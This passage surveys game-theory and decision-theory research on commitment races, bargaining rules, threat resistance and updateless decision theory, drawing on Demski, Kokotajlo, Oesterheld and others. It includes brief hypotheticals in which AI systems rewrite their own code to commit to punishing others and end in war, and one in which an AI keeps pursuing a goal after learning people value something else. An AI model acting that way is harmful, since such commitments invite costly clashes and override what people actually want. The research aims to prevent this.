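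As with Demski's players, the outcome depends on the order in which they learn about each other. A player gives in to the commitments she knows about when she makes her choice. If Row reads that Column has committed to going straight, she swerves and gets 1. If she commits before reading anything about him, and he reads about her later, she gets 5. She therefore has a reason to stop investigating him and commit, even though they would both be better off if both thought for longer.

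Players with good intentions may still clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily, but their ideas of bullying differ slightly. One considers it bullying to demand more than your share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both players the same fraction of the most each could have gained. When the two systems meet many years later, this difference leads them to war.

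Suppose two players are dividing $10, and Column has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of their maximum, which is $6.67 for Row and $3.33 for Column. If Row has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Column to the Nash solution, they demand $11.67 between them, and each thinks the other is the bully.

Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes even intelligent players to commit before they are wise enough to see this coming and make better commitments. He thinks threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people because people can't easily bind themselves, while a program can do so by changing its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she couldn't commit to it. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved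 to be updateless, and he is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything.

A third objection is that anyone foolish enough to commit for this reason would also fall for other bad arguments for acting before it is too late, and so would be too incompetent to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it. He also says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

The pressure to commit depends heavily on how bad a clash is. In Chicken with the usual payoffs, where two waiting drivers get 3 each, committing is better as long as the chance that the other driver commits is below two thirds. If a crash instead gives each driver a payoff of -100, that chance has to be below about 2%, so careful players would rarely commit blindly. However, a worse crash also makes a driver who sees a commitment more certain to give in. A player who is confident that nobody else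 has committed therefore still wants to be first, and two players can both be wrongly confident of this.

Another possible defence is to avoid finding out what the other player has committed to. A blindfolded driver won't swerve just because the other driver has thrown away his steering wheel, so a driver who knows about the blindfold gains nothing by throwing his wheel away. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on a similar idea, that a player can resist influence by not simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and conceded that commitment races might remain a serious problem. If both drivers are blindfolded, each still has to choose between swerving and going straight without knowing what the other will do. The defence also has players commit before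 looking at each other, which is the behaviour the race encourages.

### No strategy is best against everyone

A commenter on Demski's post, cousin_it, thinks part of the problem has no solution, because the best way to play depends on who else is playing. In Chicken, a driver should swerve against an opponent who always goes straight, but go straight against one who will respond by swerving. Suppose she can't tell which kind she is facing. Swerving gets her a payoff of 1 either way, while going straight gets her 0 against an opponent who always goes straight and 5 against one who responds by swerving. She should therefore go straight if fewer than 80% of opponents always go straight.

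Another commenter argues more generally that if a game has several equilibria and different players aim for different ones, no strategy can be best against all of them. The same holds for programs that reason about each other by proof, because for any such program, someone could write another that tries to defect against it specifically.

Demski accepts this but thinks it doesn't address his complaint. A single player facing uncertainty also has no action that is best in every possible world, but she can still use decision theory to work out which action is best given her beliefs. He wants an equally satisfying account of games. Nash equilibrium doesn't provide one, because it assumes the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in.

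Another reply is that game theory doesn't need to explain how players reason. It applies even to side-blotched lizards, whose three mating types don't reason about their strategies. On this view, game theory sets limits that no decision theory can overcome. That seems right about what one player can achieve alone, but it doesn't help a player choose a policy.

A defender of UDT in the discussion also argues that it can handle bullies in Chicken. A UDT player should swerve against a madman who would have gone straight anyway, but crash into a clever opponent who turned himself into a madman because he predicted that she would swerve. By this argument, the clever opponent would have predicted the crash and so would never have become a madman. A critic replies that this requires her to disregard even what she has proved about her opponent when she chooses her policy, and that nobody knows how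 to do this in general.

The defender then writes a specific program that chooses the action with the highest payoff it can prove it will get. In Chicken, it swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. The critic asks what a human should do against this program if it has far more computing power and can simulate the human's decisions. The critic would go straight, because the program would work this out and swerve.

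The defender agrees that the human wins if the human assumes the program's axioms are consistent. The program can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, so the human can predict the program better than it can predict itself. The human gets 5 and the program gets 1, even though the program can predict everything the human does.

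## Proposals for players at the same level

When each player tries to make the other adapt, both may commit to going straight and crash. Researchers have proposed four kinds of remedy. Players could learn from experience, agree to make punishments less harmful, divide things in a way that threats can't change, or leave their commitments open to revision.

### Games in logical time

Players normally need many games to learn how others behave. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) argues that players who reason about each other have a series of games to learn from even if they play only once. For example, a chess player imagines moving her bishop, sees that she would lose, and leaves it where it is. Her real move depends on the imagined game, so Demski says the real game comes later in "logical time". Players can also imagine the game they are about to play, but with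 players who have had less time to think.

Suppose that after thinking for n minutes, each player in the prisoner's dilemma does what the other would have done after n − 1 minutes. If both would cooperate on instinct, they cooperate however long they think. They are playing tit-for-tat in a game that happens only once. FairBot resembles grim trigger, a harsher strategy that defects forever once the other player has defected.

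But if both players' instinct is to defect, they keep defecting. If only one would cooperate on instinct, they swap actions with each extra minute of thinking, so the result depends on when they stop.

This is the folk-theorem problem again. Demski traces the difficulty to an observation by Yoav Shoham and colleagues that a player in a repeated game has to learn how the other behaves and also teach the other by rewarding and punishing. It is hard to say how she should do both. Repeating the whole series doesn't help, because that is a longer repeated game.

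A commenter suggested that players could learn from earlier rounds without using strategies that depend on them. Demski replied that the learning method could still train the other player. In Chicken, it could learn that going straight trains the other driver to swerve, and so keep going straight.

The formal results so far are discouraging. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Demski reports that agents who use it to choose actions can learn to predict each other and end up roughly in correlated equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. These agents learn from a series of similar games but consider only the payoff of the current decision, so they never use later games to reward cooperation in earlier ones.

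Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition and doesn't want anyone to define it formally. Another commenter, dranorter, asks when two players would have a reason to imagine the same series of games. If Row thinks she is in the tenth round and Column thinks he is in the first, she may punish him for something he doesn't think he did.

### Haggling

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024) describes a more specific way to learn, for players who really do meet repeatedly. Each player starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the other. A hypothesis lists the replies the other player might make in each of a limited number of situations, but not how likely each reply is. Its value is the payoff that the player can guarantee herself if it is true. She then does the following:

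1. Cross out every hypothesis that experience has contradicted.
2. Pick the remaining hypothesis with the highest value. If several tie, pick one at random, favouring those she considered more likely at the start.
3. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until the other player does something it excludes, then go back to step 1.

One hypothesis on every list allows the other player to do anything, so she never runs out.

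In the prisoner's dilemma, each player begins with the hypothesis that it can get 5 every round by defecting against a cooperator. Both defect, which immediately refutes both hypotheses. They then try slightly lower demands, such as getting 5 in most rounds, and keep lowering them until both can be met at once. Two similar players should eventually demand about 3 each.

The players still need to start cooperating at the same time. Their lists therefore include "password" hypotheses, which predict that after a player makes a particular series of moves, the other player will cooperate for as long as she does. If both players finish a password in the same round, each sees the other cooperate and continues. Otherwise, they usually soon refute their hypotheses and try other passwords.

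Two propositions have proofs. In the first, if one of the player's hypotheses is true, her average payoff approaches at least the value of that hypothesis as she becomes more patient. She never crosses out the true hypothesis, so whichever one she follows has at least as high a value. Until experience contradicts the hypothesis she is following, the other player's behavior is consistent with it, so she gets roughly its value. She may lose something each time she switches, but she switches only finitely many times. The second proposition extends this result to every hypothesis of this kind by lengthening her list of hypotheses as she becomes more patient.

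Both propositions assume that she can always undo the effects of her earlier moves. This excludes an opponent who plays grim trigger. A haggler would defect against this opponent in the first round and never get more than 1 per round afterwards.

The propositions also concern one learner at a time. For two hagglers playing each other, the conjecture is that they settle either near a Pareto efficient outcome or in a pattern where one plays the strategy that guarantees her minimax value and the other plays a best response. In that second case, both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and in Chicken one driver swerves and gets 1 while the other gets 5.

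Players have a reason to be stubborn. A player who starts with more ambitious hypotheses lowers her demands more slowly, so a similar but slightly less ambitious opponent will probably let her exploit him some of the time. Designers would therefore want to give their players ambitious hypotheses, which moves the commitment race to the choice of starting beliefs. If both designers do this, their players will haggle for longer and may use up the passwords they need to cooperate.

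With three or more players, some can form a coalition and stop negotiating once they have what they want. Suppose each of three players names another. If two name each other, they get 5 each and the third gets 0. If no two players name each other, all three get 4. Each player tries for 5 until two of them name each other, and those two then keep doing so. The result is Pareto efficient, but if each player is equally likely to be left out, each expects only 3.33 at the start, so all three would have preferred that no two name each other. In other games, a coalition can settle on an outcome that isn't Pareto efficient.

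Kosoy, who supervised this work and supplied the original idea, wrote in a later review that the argument is "pretty informal" and that there isn't yet a rigorous conjecture. She hopes it can eventually cover players who meet once and can read each other's source code.

### Making punishments less harmful

Another approach is to limit the damage when players do clash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider people who let representatives play a game for them. Before the game, the people can agree to change their representatives' instructions. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave nobody worse off than under the original instructions. The people can agree to such a change without knowing how likely the representatives are to clash.

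In the earlier threat game, the threatener demands 2. If the target refuses, she can punish him, which lowers her payoff by 1 and his by 10. Suppose both people tell their representatives to replace this punishment with a token one that lowers her payoff by 1 and his by only 3. The representatives must still act as if it lowered his by 10. They then make, resist and carry out threats exactly as often as before. She wins just as often, and he loses 7 less whenever she punishes him.

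Oesterheld and Conitzer prove results of this kind by assuming that representatives never use an action that is always worse than another and play games with the same structure in the same way. They also show that finding safe improvements can be computationally hard.

However, a target who expects a milder punishment may give his representative different instructions. If the token punishment lowered his payoff by only 1, he would do better to tell his representative to refuse every demand, since paying lowers it by 2. The threatener would then have no reason to accept the change. She can also gain too much from the change. If punishing him didn't lower her own payoff, she would have a reason to commit to the threat even if she thought he would probably refuse.

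DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) address this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. In their version, programs that are about to reach an inefficient outcome can renegotiate. The three prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about what players believe, each player prefers to submit a program that will renegotiate. Each player also prefers to accept at least those improvements that give her no more than her lowest payoff among efficient outcomes.

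In Chicken, that payoff is 1, which a driver gets by swerving when the other goes straight. Two programs that were about to crash could therefore use shared randomness to both swerve one time in three and crash otherwise, which would give each of them 1 on average instead of 0. A driver who would have swerved out of fear still gets no more than 1 by going straight, so he has no new reason to do so. If the programs replaced every crash with 3 each, he would go straight, and a driver who had expected to get 5 would object.

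DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that safe improvements can't guarantee all the players more than this without stronger assumptions about their beliefs. The guarantee is modest, because a bully who gets 5 by frightening the other driver still gets 5. Players may also disagree about which larger improvement to make, and this gives them another bargaining problem.

### Divisions that threats cannot shift

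*Threat-Resistant Bargaining Megapost* (Diffractor, 2022) addresses the division itself. It proposes the ROSE value, a rule for choosing an efficient outcome without rewarding a player for being able to hurt others at her own expense.

The Nash bargaining solution can reward threats. Suppose the threatener and the target can transfer any amount between them, and that if they don't agree, she will punish him, leaving her with −1 and him with −10. An agreement then saves them 11 in total. The Nash solution gives each of them half of this, so he pays her 4.5. If she could make him lose 100, he would pay 49.5. A threat-resistant rule ignores the punishment because she would never choose it for its own sake, so he pays nothing, however much damage she could do.

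Such a rule has to separate threats from other harmful actions. Suppose the 10 he loses comes from pollution from her factory, which earns her 1. She would run it anyway, so it seems reasonable for him to pay her to close it. Closing it saves 9 in total, and if they split this equally, he pays 5.5. But if the factory lost her 1, running it would be a threat and he would pay nothing. His payment jumps from 0 to about 5 as her profit rises from just below zero to just above it, so she has a reason to build a factory that barely makes money.

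A transparent target could read why she built the factory and refuse to pay if she did so to extract money from him. Refusing is like crashing into a driver who became a madman because he expected others to swerve. But people often build factories for several reasons, so the target would need a rule for deciding which reasons count.

A bargaining rule can meet all its designer's requirements without giving players a reason to adopt it. If one player insists on the ROSE value and another on the Nash solution, they can clash as Kokotajlo's two AI systems do over their definitions of bullying.

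Yudkowsky suggested a partial answer in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). A player can accept an offer he considers unfair with a probability just low enough that the other player gains nothing by making it. Suppose Row and Column are dividing $10, and Row proposes to keep $6.67, but Column thinks $5 each is fair. If Column accepts 74% of the time, Row expects $4.94, slightly less than the $5 she would have kept by offering half. They fail to agree about a quarter of the time, whereas they would always fail if each insisted on their own idea of fairness.

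This also gives one answer to how severely to punish someone who defects 5% more than expected, which Oesterheld, talking to Filan, says game theory leaves unclear.

### Commitments that stay open to revision

An updateless player, like anyone who commits early, may later discover an important possibility that her original beliefs left out. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that she work out what she would have believed at the start if she had known about that possibility, and then follow the policy those beliefs recommend.

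Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first but foresees her policy. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she will go straight whatever it does. A crazy predictor always goes straight.

Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so she plans to go straight. Then she sees the predictor go straight, and it occurs to her that it might be crazy. If p is the probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start, going straight is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if p is above one tenth.

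She adds the missing possibility to her original beliefs but, unlike in ordinary updating, doesn't use the predictor's move as evidence about which kind of predictor she faces. If p is only 5%, she goes straight even though the predictor already has.

A normal predictor can exploit her openness. If it knows that p is above one tenth, it can go straight, make her think of crazy predictors, and wait for her to swerve. She then gets −1 against a predictor that would otherwise have swerved and left her with 0. She could prevent this by refusing to revise her policy whenever revision would make her exploitable, but she would then crash into the crazy predictors.

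The example shows that no policy can always be both best by her revised beliefs and safe from this kind of exploitation. Macé and colleagues prefer the policy that is best by her revised beliefs, but they don't settle how she should choose the probability she gives to crazy predictors. The policy's success depends on that probability.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) extends the idea to ordinary learning. Omega, the predictor from the bets on pi, tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, provided that you would have paid him $100 after tails. It lands tails, and he asks you for the $100. An updateless player pays. Omega then returns every week to ask again about the same toss, and the updateless player pays every time, for the sake of a heads outcome that never happened.

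This is what her original beliefs recommend, but those beliefs may also contain strange possibilities. Demski imagines that she gives a 50% chance to having been born in a world of lizards who reward people whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. If the reward is large enough, she will refuse him on Earth for the rest of her life, no matter how clear it becomes that she isn't among the lizards. Demski therefore suggests that players eventually learn from each observation, but slowly enough to keep most of the benefits of being updateless.

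One objection is that a player who expects to change her mind has a reason to rewrite herself so that she won't. Demski replies that she has this reason only if she trusts her original beliefs. If she is still working out which beliefs she should have started with, she may want to stay open to revising them.

*Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) gives a more concrete proposal, in which the player treats her hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, she falls back on learning from evidence in the ordinary way. Otherwise, she chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback.

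In Demski's example, an AI system thinks people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and it will find out which within seconds of being switched on. Rainbows are worth 100 if people value rainbows, and puppies are worth 90 if people value puppies. People also care just as much about what the system would have made if they had valued the other. Always making rainbows is worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, an average of 100. Making whatever people turn out to value averages only 95. So an updateless system always makes rainbows, even after it learns that people value puppies.

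The bargaining rule requires a policy to score at least 90 under the puppy hypothesis, as ordinary learning would, so the system can't ignore that hypothesis. No policy here improves on ordinary learning under both hypotheses, so the system makes whatever people value. In general, the rule chooses a policy that can't be improved under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. An updateless player with some other set of starting beliefs would choose the same policy.

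The rule fails if two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so neither can gain from a bargain that both accept. The product of gains is then always zero, so the rule can't favour outcomes that are better for the other hypotheses. Demski admits that this would be common with a broad enough set of hypotheses.

A commenter also argued that always making rainbows is the right choice in this example. Demski answered that this would be an avoidable catastrophe if people valued puppies. But the bargaining rule guarantees only that each hypothesis does at least as well as under ordinary learning. If people value rainbows, the bargain is worth 100, while always making rainbows would be worth 200.

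The LessWrong entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited by Demski in May 2026, defines the approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. How much to change them and whether this would help two players coordinate are still in dispute. Demski had called the second question unclear in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, though he thought players might agree more easily if they built their starting beliefs carefully. He also suggested that hierarchies like Kosoy's might work with this approach.

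In the comments on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky objects that updateless players have no reason to avoid information, since they react to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says the problem is deciding in advance how much the information should affect their actions. Responding to the other player helps in some situations but invites exploitation in others. Players who start with different beliefs will decide differently and may clash.

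Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve this. A smarter player finds it easier to beat a human at Go but no easier to beat a copy of herself. Similarly, smarter players may find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to get a little more than their share.

Another commenter there proposes updating on calculations but not on observations. Players would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, which should remove much of the pressure from commitment races. A reviewer of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* takes a similar position. Soto replies that some players might still gain by ignoring what they calculate, so everyone would need to expect the others to follow the same rule.

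The proposal would also undermine metathreats that work through logical counterfactuals. Kosoy's two-stage procedure works only if Row keeps to her chosen strategy after predicting Column's action. If she updated on the prediction, she would defect against a cooperator, and Column would have no reason to cooperate. Players who update on their calculations could still use metathreats, but they would have to commit to them beforehand, for example by rewriting their own programs.
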